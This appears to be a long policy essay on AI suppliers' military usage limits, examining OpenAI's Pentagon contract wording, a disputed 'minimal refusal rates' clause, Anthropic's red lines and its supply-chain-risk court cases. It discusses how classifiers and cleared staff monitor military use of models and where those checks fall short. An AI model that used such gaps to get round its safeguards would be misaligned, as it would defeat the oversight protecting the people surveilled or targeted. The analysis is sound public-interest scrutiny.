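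Axon's change was more clearly a reversal. In 2019 it held back from putting face matching on police cameras, and six years later it supplied cameras with face matching for a trial in Edmonton. It broke no promise, because it had promised only to wait. Axon described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, who had chaired Axon's ethics board before resigning in 2022 over a plan for Taser-armed drones, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting.

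### Harmless work under the old bans

Companies that loosened their military limits reply that the old bans also blocked work almost nobody objects to. OpenAI's example was the DARPA project, and Makanju also mentioned talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. A veterans' hospital might well avoid a product whose terms prohibit "military" use, even if the supplier would never enforce the rule against it.

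This is a good reason to revise a blanket ban, but it doesn't make the revision a clarification, and it justifies only part of what the companies later allowed. OpenAI could have kept "military and warfare" and added an exception for cyber defence and health care. Google's 2018 principles had ruled out weapons while naming cybersecurity and veterans' health care as work Google would continue, and Anthropic named foreign intelligence analysis as the specific use it permitted. The Anduril partnership and Scale AI's operational planning required much broader permission than health care work did.

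A narrow exception can allow work that sounds harmless but still supports lethal force. Clegg described the purpose of Oracle's maintenance work with Llama as getting "critical aircraft back in service", and some of those aircraft may carry weapons. The Intercept made a similar point about OpenAI, arguing that even office work for an army helps an institution whose main purpose is lethal force. People who accept that argument will prefer a complete ban, even though it would rule out some useful projects. A complete ban is also easier to check, because an outsider only needs to know who the customer is.

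## Limits that follow the law: OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

Meta and Anthropic kept their published bans but exempted chosen government customers. A supplier can instead agree to an *all-lawful-purposes clause*, which lets a government customer use an AI system for anything the law allows. Legislators and courts then decide what is off limits. If the contract also refers to the customer's own policies, the customer decides part of it too. These limits can therefore change without any change to the contract.

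A serious argument for such clauses is that armed forces answer to an elected government and the courts, while nobody elects a software company's executives. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of military AI and former OpenAI engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, finds it worrying that private corporations make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations" (The Intercept, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). But few laws deal specifically with military AI, which weakens the argument. US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the Pentagon that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

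### What the Pentagon asked for

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for a range of military tasks.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the terms in more detail, using documents the outlet later obtained in court. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", to advise the Pentagon on adopting AI, and to forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. All four contracts named intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas for refining the models. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, thought this cast doubt on the red lines that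 OpenAI and Anthropic later announced. But this is weak evidence of a contradiction, since autonomous systems can include supply trucks as well as weapons.

The Pentagon set tougher terms six months later. In a Department of War (2026) strategy memo signed on 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

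The same memo weakened the Pentagon's internal rules while the Pentagon was asking suppliers to trust them. Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. He also told the CDAO to align existing AI policy with the memo.

Anthropic refused such terms, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, as it had threatened to do. xAI reached an agreement for classified systems in February, and OpenAI signed one on 27 February.

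### The contract language of 28 February

The next day, OpenAI defended its decision in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The post announced three red lines and quoted two paragraphs of the contract, which begin by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI stated its red lines without exceptions, but in the contract each of them depends on some other rule.

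| Red line in OpenAI's post | Contract text of 28 February | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Law and Pentagon policy |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information about US persons, "as consistent with these authorities" | The Constitution, statutes, a presidential order and Pentagon directives |
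| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores | The system will not take over decisions that need a human's approval "under the same authorities" | Law and Pentagon policy |

The weapons clause has no effect unless some rule requires human control. The rule most likely to do so is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The contract cites the version of 25 January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). That version requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

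The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but most must pass a review in which three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Some weapons are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a base or a ship. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so a model that conducted a cyberattack without human involvement would breach OpenAI's clause only if some other rule required human control.

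Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. A weapon's classification can also matter. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, and semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review.

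The wording of OpenAI's clause only weakly supports the reading that it always applies, which OpenAI could defend by arguing that the directive demands human judgment for every weapon. The clause applies "in any case where" a rule requires human control, which suggests that in other cases no rule does. A Pentagon lawyer could add that judgment isn't the same as control, and that a commander exercises judgment by deciding to launch the weapon. Even on OpenAI's reading, a model that recommends targets for an officer to approve isn't directing a weapon "independently".

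The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing, which protects people from weapons that malfunction but not from fully autonomous weapons that work as intended.

The surveillance clause cites the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which regulates spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. It also cites Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies and which a president can amend without Congress. The contract further cites Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". This requirement is a real restriction, because an analyst's curiosity about an American isn't enough to meet it.

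The phrase "unconstrained monitoring" restricts much less. As with the similar wording in OpenAI's national security principles, the restriction might not cover even a very large surveillance programme, because almost every government programme of this kind has some constraint, such as a time limit on keeping data or a requirement for a supervisor's signature. A final sentence bars use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act", a nineteenth-century statute that keeps the military out of ordinary policing except where Congress has authorised it.

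### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI anticipated the objection that the government might change the rules. It said that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its models would have to meet current standards even if those laws or policies changed later.

The quoted clauses don't support this. Only Directive 3000.09 is cited with a version date. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 are part of their usual names, and Congress has amended both many times. Executive Order 12333 is cited without a date. The other references are to "applicable law", "applicable DoD directives" and whatever "Department policy requires", which most naturally mean the rules in force when someone uses the system.

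The contract's one date limits the Pentagon less than it seems to, because it appears in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to Pentagon policy in general. If the Pentagon dropped its language on human judgment, it could argue that its policy no longer required human control and that only the 2023 testing standard still applied. OpenAI could reply that the parties would probably not have dated the directive if they had meant to follow later versions. That argument is reasonable, but it applies only to the directive and not to the surveillance laws.

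Freezing the 2023 directive would also preserve any power to waive it. A legislative provision in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, which implies the Pentagon can grant them.

An unpublished clause may say that all the cited laws apply as they stood in February 2026. If so, OpenAI's claim is correct, and the company could easily have proved it by quoting the clause.

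### The additions of 2 March

OpenAI's announcement drew wide criticism, and within days the company and the Pentagon added two provisions. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon states its understanding that the first prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

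OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This exclusion appears only in OpenAI's description of the changes, not in the provisions it quoted. Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept for *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that he didn't believe the contract contained the exclusion, because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence analysis, such as on the war with Iran. Carson isn't a neutral witness, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. The Pentagon didn't answer The Intercept's request for comment.

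The mention of commercial data responded to an established practice. In 2021, Senator Ron Wyden's office found that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant, with approval from the agency's lawyers. When asked about analysing such data at scale, OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, nevertheless said that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Pentagon evidently thought otherwise, and its view of the law matters a good deal under a clause that allows all lawful uses.

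### An example: who attended the protest?

Suppose a Pentagon office that protects military bases buys a month of phone-location data for an American city and loads it into OpenAI's model. The office asks which phones were at a protest on a certain afternoon and where those phones were overnight, which effectively gives it a list of protesters' homes.

Under the February text, the office has a fair chance of defending the request. It can say that it bought the data lawfully and needed no warrant, as the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers had concluded about similar purchases. It can argue that the requirement of a foreign intelligence purpose doesn't apply, because that requirement covers "intelligence activities" and its own work is base security. It can also deny that the monitoring was "unconstrained", since it asked about one event on one afternoon. The bar on law enforcement doesn't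 help the protesters if nobody plans to arrest them. OpenAI could dispute each of these points, but it would be arguing with the government about the meaning of surveillance law.

The March additions closed a real gap, at least on paper. On an ordinary reading, the contract now forbids the request even if the law permits it, because the additions expressly cover commercially acquired information and the office can hardly claim that it identified the protesters by accident.

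The published text leaves some room for argument because it doesn't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". Carson doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", might also support a claim that the parties meant to prohibit only what the law already prohibits, although the specific mention of commercial data counts against that.

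The outcome is less certain if the office instead asks which phones spent time near a suspected foreign agent who was at the protest. The model would return many of the same phones, but the office could say that it was investigating the agent and learned about the Americans incidentally. US agencies have long maintained that they may lawfully collect information on Americans this way while targeting foreigners. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card" for similar reasons.

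### Technical safeguards in place of wording

OpenAI doesn't rest its case on the contract's wording alone. It also relies on three technical safeguards, which it considers better protection than a usage policy:

- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone.
- OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers, programs that examine requests or answers and can flag or block prohibited ones. It says that it keeps "full discretion" over this stack and won't supply models without their guardrails.
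- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay "in the loop".

There is a good argument for backing the contract with classifiers and cleared staff. A contract term helps only after someone discovers a violation, and a supplier that cannot see into a classified network will probably never discover one. A classifier can stop a forbidden request before the model answers it, and cleared staff may notice a pattern that no outsider could see. OpenAI adds that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

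The cloud restriction also helps prevent some autonomous weapons, because a drone that must keep fighting after it loses its radio link can't depend on a model in a data centre. But OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment" is too strong. A weapon with a working connection could receive its targets from a remote model, and a model in the cloud could draw up a target list for many weapons at once.

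Classifiers have a different weakness. In the protest example, a classifier could probably recognise that the coordinates were in an American city, but it couldn't tell whether the office had a lawful reason to ask, which is what matters under an all-lawful-purposes clause. If OpenAI blocked the request and the Pentagon's lawyers considered it legal, the two sides would have to consult the contract to see whose decision prevails.

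That isn't clear from the published clauses. OpenAI says in its own explanation that it controls its safety stack, but the contract language it quotes doesn't include this. According to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. So the technical safeguards also depend on the contract's wording, since OpenAI can keep them only as long as the contract entitles it to.

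Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division, saw no way for OpenAI to clear this up "except release the contract". But Mulligan told a member of the public that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". Rozenshtein thought OpenAI might have known the red lines were "fake" and wanted them for publicity, or that OpenAI and the Pentagon might have understood the contract differently, which he took as a sign of unskilled negotiation. OpenAI's willingness to add language on commercial data fits the second explanation somewhat better, because a company that wanted only good publicity would have had less reason to negotiate over a specific practice.

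### The papers released in September 2026

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages. The Intercept disclosed that it has a separate copyright case against OpenAI.

The papers confirm part of OpenAI's account. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at "combatant commands", the headquarters that direct operations. Their stated job is to help government staff install and use the system. They may also watch for misuse, but that would mean policing the people they were sent to help. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might show how much power OpenAI has, but the government blacked out all of it. The released papers on Google and xAI have no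 such section, but that means little because the government hadn't yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks.

Another passage caused a dispute. A version of the contract numbered P00003 listed "Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defined them as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicated that both had agreed to an expanded version P00003.

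The Intercept asked everyone involved whether the phrase had been in the signed contract, and the answers changed over several days:

1. The Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.
2. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.
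3. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft, but he wasn't sure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
4. The lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow at some later date.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the language and that OpenAI had rejected it and "never agreed" to such a requirement. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's because it would be true even if the phrase had been in force for three weeks in February and the later agreement had replaced it.

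OpenAI's account is plausible, although the outlet had requested only final documents and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. Officials who process such requests can easily pick the wrong file, and the lawyer's first confirmation may have relied on that same file. The text that both parties signed on February 6 would show whether the account is true. The February 27 amendment still has the heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted the text underneath.

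Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean few or no safeguards on the model. The phrase could also mean something milder, because a consumer chatbot refuses many requests that a military analyst may lawfully make. ChatGPT, for example, declined when the outlet asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. If the phrase appeared only in a draft, it is evidence that the Pentagon wanted minimal refusal, but not that OpenAI provided it. The Pentagon's preference still matters, because a model trained to refuse very little would leave the classifiers and the contract as the main safeguards.

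### The May agreements and later changes

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gives no contract terms. DW reported that Anthropic was missing because of its dispute over safety restrictions.

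OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It is unknown whether the others received the March additions, but the leaked parts of Google's agreement suggest that at least Google did not get the same wording. Google's agreement says the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, while OpenAI's says "shall not". In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether they were identical, whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May, and whether the Pentagon used AI to analyse location data it had bought.

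By then President Trump had issued an order that could affect OpenAI's technical safeguards. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An update to OpenAI's classifiers might well count as a material modification. OpenAI could keep its classifiers if the government approved them, but it would then lack the "full discretion" it described in February. Cutting off service after a violation would be even harder to reconcile with the order.

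Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, subject to temporary waivers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads this as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires agencies to respect civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses such assurances as lip service. The assurances, like OpenAI's February text, depend on what the law already forbids.

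The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger US troops and allies, and asked what the Pentagon would do if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported his letter. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in July. A looser directive would test OpenAI's claim about frozen rules, because the company would have to hold the Pentagon to the 2023 version after the Pentagon had withdrawn it.

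The national security principles that OpenAI added to its usage policy in October 2026 might not bind the Pentagon. The contract clauses that OpenAI has quoted don't mention that policy, and Hegseth's January memo was written to keep such policies from limiting lawful military work.

Congress could still make the contract stricter. In 2026, a Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while a House committee preferred to leave more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. But if Congress required human control over some class of weapons, OpenAI's clause would cover that class from the day the law took effect, with no need to amend the contract.

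## Enforcing a limit against a powerful customer

Of the four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025, only Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then barred Anthropic's products from defence work under two statutes. The two courts that have ruled on the bans reached opposite results.

### The two red lines

Much of the reliable detail about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on use. Anthropic agreed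 to remove most of them but insisted on keeping two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", or what its public statements call fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic justified the weapons limit by saying that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. That reason would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second argument would apply even to a model that worked perfectly, and it is also a direct objection to an all-lawful-purposes clause.

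Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to early March 2026. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred.

### The deadline and the two designations

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. The defence secretary praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to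 supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, the same week Anthropic loosened its promise to pause development of dangerous models. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

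At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own agreement the same day.

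Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Lin limited the damage with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company with the same principles might have had to sign.

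### Why the courts disagreed

Both statutes let the defence secretary exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure against attacks on Pentagon systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
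| Court and date | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin held that distrust based on a company's criticism did not make the company a saboteur.

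Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. Michael had written that the risk increased when the company began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance". Yet the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years and had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while they were in force. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but it had no authority to make every defence contractor stop doing business with Anthropic.

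The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered only the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

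Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as requiring the same malicious intent as the older one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). There is a good textual argument for her view, because "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general word by the words around it. The majority answered, correctly, that people can manipulate something without a bad motive. "Any person" is clearly broader than "an adversary", although a law can apply to everyone and still require malice.

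Under the majority's reading, any large developer could become a supply chain risk if the Pentagon objected to its models' refusals, since all large developers train their models to refuse some requests. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that ordinary model training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can all count as manipulation. OpenAI's classifiers might count too.

The courts disagreed about free speech, and the different statutes don't explain why. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. Hegseth's deadline supports that view, because he demanded that the company sign, not that it stay quiet. Michael's memo supports Lin's opposing view, because it gives the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the ban. The government also told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter its model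 whatever the contract said, which Lin took as a concession that signing would not have spared the company. Her finding fits the government's words better, but the refusal and the criticism were closely connected, and it is hard to know what would have happened without one of them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the advance notice Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The panel had treated the missing notice as a harmless error. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). The government replied on 18 November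 that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek reported.

Two days later, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

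The surviving ban is much narrower than the one Hegseth first announced. It covers only work on Pentagon contracts, so a contractor may still use Claude for unrelated business. According to Steptoe, by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Other agencies may buy from Anthropic. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that the company was offering its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud. Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun deploying an earlier Mythos model in April.

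### The Pentagon's case

Michael defended the ban on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he objected that the company's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He argued that the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a product that neither they nor the Pentagon can use for their work is a supply chain risk.

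The Pentagon has a stronger argument about reliability. A commander who builds a system around a model needs it to work in combat. If the model refuses a request, or the supplier claims a breach and withdraws service, there may be no time to switch to another and people may die, even if nobody acted with malice. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, called this "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). At the appeal hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

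Some evidence supported the concern. Claude had refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

Michael's favourite example is missile defence. In a podcast covered by WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), he described a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that a human operator might be unable to pick out the target, and that an automatic response in space would put few people at risk. In a later interview, reported in NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*, he claimed that Anthropic's answer was essentially that the Pentagon should call the company when it happened.

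If Anthropic did propose a phone call, the Pentagon was right to reject it, because nobody can negotiate an exception in 90 seconds. The two sides could have written an exception for missile defence in advance, but they may not have needed one. A limit on *lethal* autonomous warfare would not, on its ordinary meaning, stop a system from destroying a missile with nobody aboard.

Michael also compared Claude to an aircraft, arguing that Boeing doesn't tell the Pentagon where it may fly. But aircraft makers do tell customers what a plane can't safely do, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly that Claude couldn't safely be used for them. The comparison is a stronger argument against the surveillance limit, which rested on Anthropic's judgment about what a democracy should permit.

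These arguments are a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar a contractor from using Claude to write its own marketing material, as Hegseth's first announcement did.

### Anthropic's conduct against its words

Anthropic's red lines still allowed extensive military work. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an April D.C. Circuit order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reported that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. CNBC reported that the Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, even after the contract talks collapsed.

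None of these accounts describes Claude monitoring Americans or directing a weapon without human control, so none shows that the Pentagon crossed either line. But the reports are too vague to rule it out. Anthropic objected to those two uses, not to taking part in war.

Michael's complaints suggest that Anthropic's limits were wider than the two it talked about. He has said that he found a ban on battlefield management when he read the existing contract about six months into his job, which would be around November 2025. He was probably right about that contract, because Anthropic's 2023 usage policy contained the same ban. But Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, and by late February only two were in dispute. His statement to CNBC a year later is therefore misleading about what Anthropic refused. It is more accurate for defence contractors that use Claude on ordinary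 commercial terms, which still prohibit weapons development.

The limits were also narrower than Anthropic's public account. When the company announced its exceptions for government agencies in 2024, it said that its ban on malicious cyber operations would remain. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, according to Lin's order. Few readers of the 2024 announcement would have expected this, though Anthropic could argue that an attack authorised by a government isn't "malicious".

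The red lines may have been somewhat flexible. In a court declaration, Michael recalled a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the lines. He presented this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations, while Lin described it as an offer to permit an exception. Her description is fairer to Anthropic, but it also means the company was prepared to consider a use it had publicly ruled out, which a strict red line would not allow.

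Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Michael's memo accused the company's leadership of questioning the use of its technology during active operations. The evidence for this accusation was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and the government's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the ethics of the operation or something else. Before the designations, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

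The D.C. Circuit majority took a less favourable view and, according to Steptoe, accepted that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. If this refers to the same episode, Lin's more detailed account supports only the weaker claim that somebody asked a question.

### How a supplier learns of a breach

Anthropic would probably not know if the Pentagon crossed either line. The limits are "purely contractual", in Lin's words, and the company can't see what Pentagon staff ask Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything. The government nevertheless banned Anthropic because it feared the company's control over Claude.

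A limit that the supplier can't police may still have some effect if people inside the Pentagon act on it. Military lawyers might advise against a use that the contract forbids, and an officer who objected to that use could point to the text.

A supplier can learn from outsiders how a customer is using its technology, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military. In May 2025, after protests by its staff, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

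Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September 2025, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records, without looking at the customer's data, and that these records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the use of storage in the Netherlands.

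So Microsoft had relevant evidence in its own records but did not act on it until journalists told it what to look for. The journalists depended on leaked documents and sources willing to talk. Enforcement also came late for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before Microsoft cut off the services.

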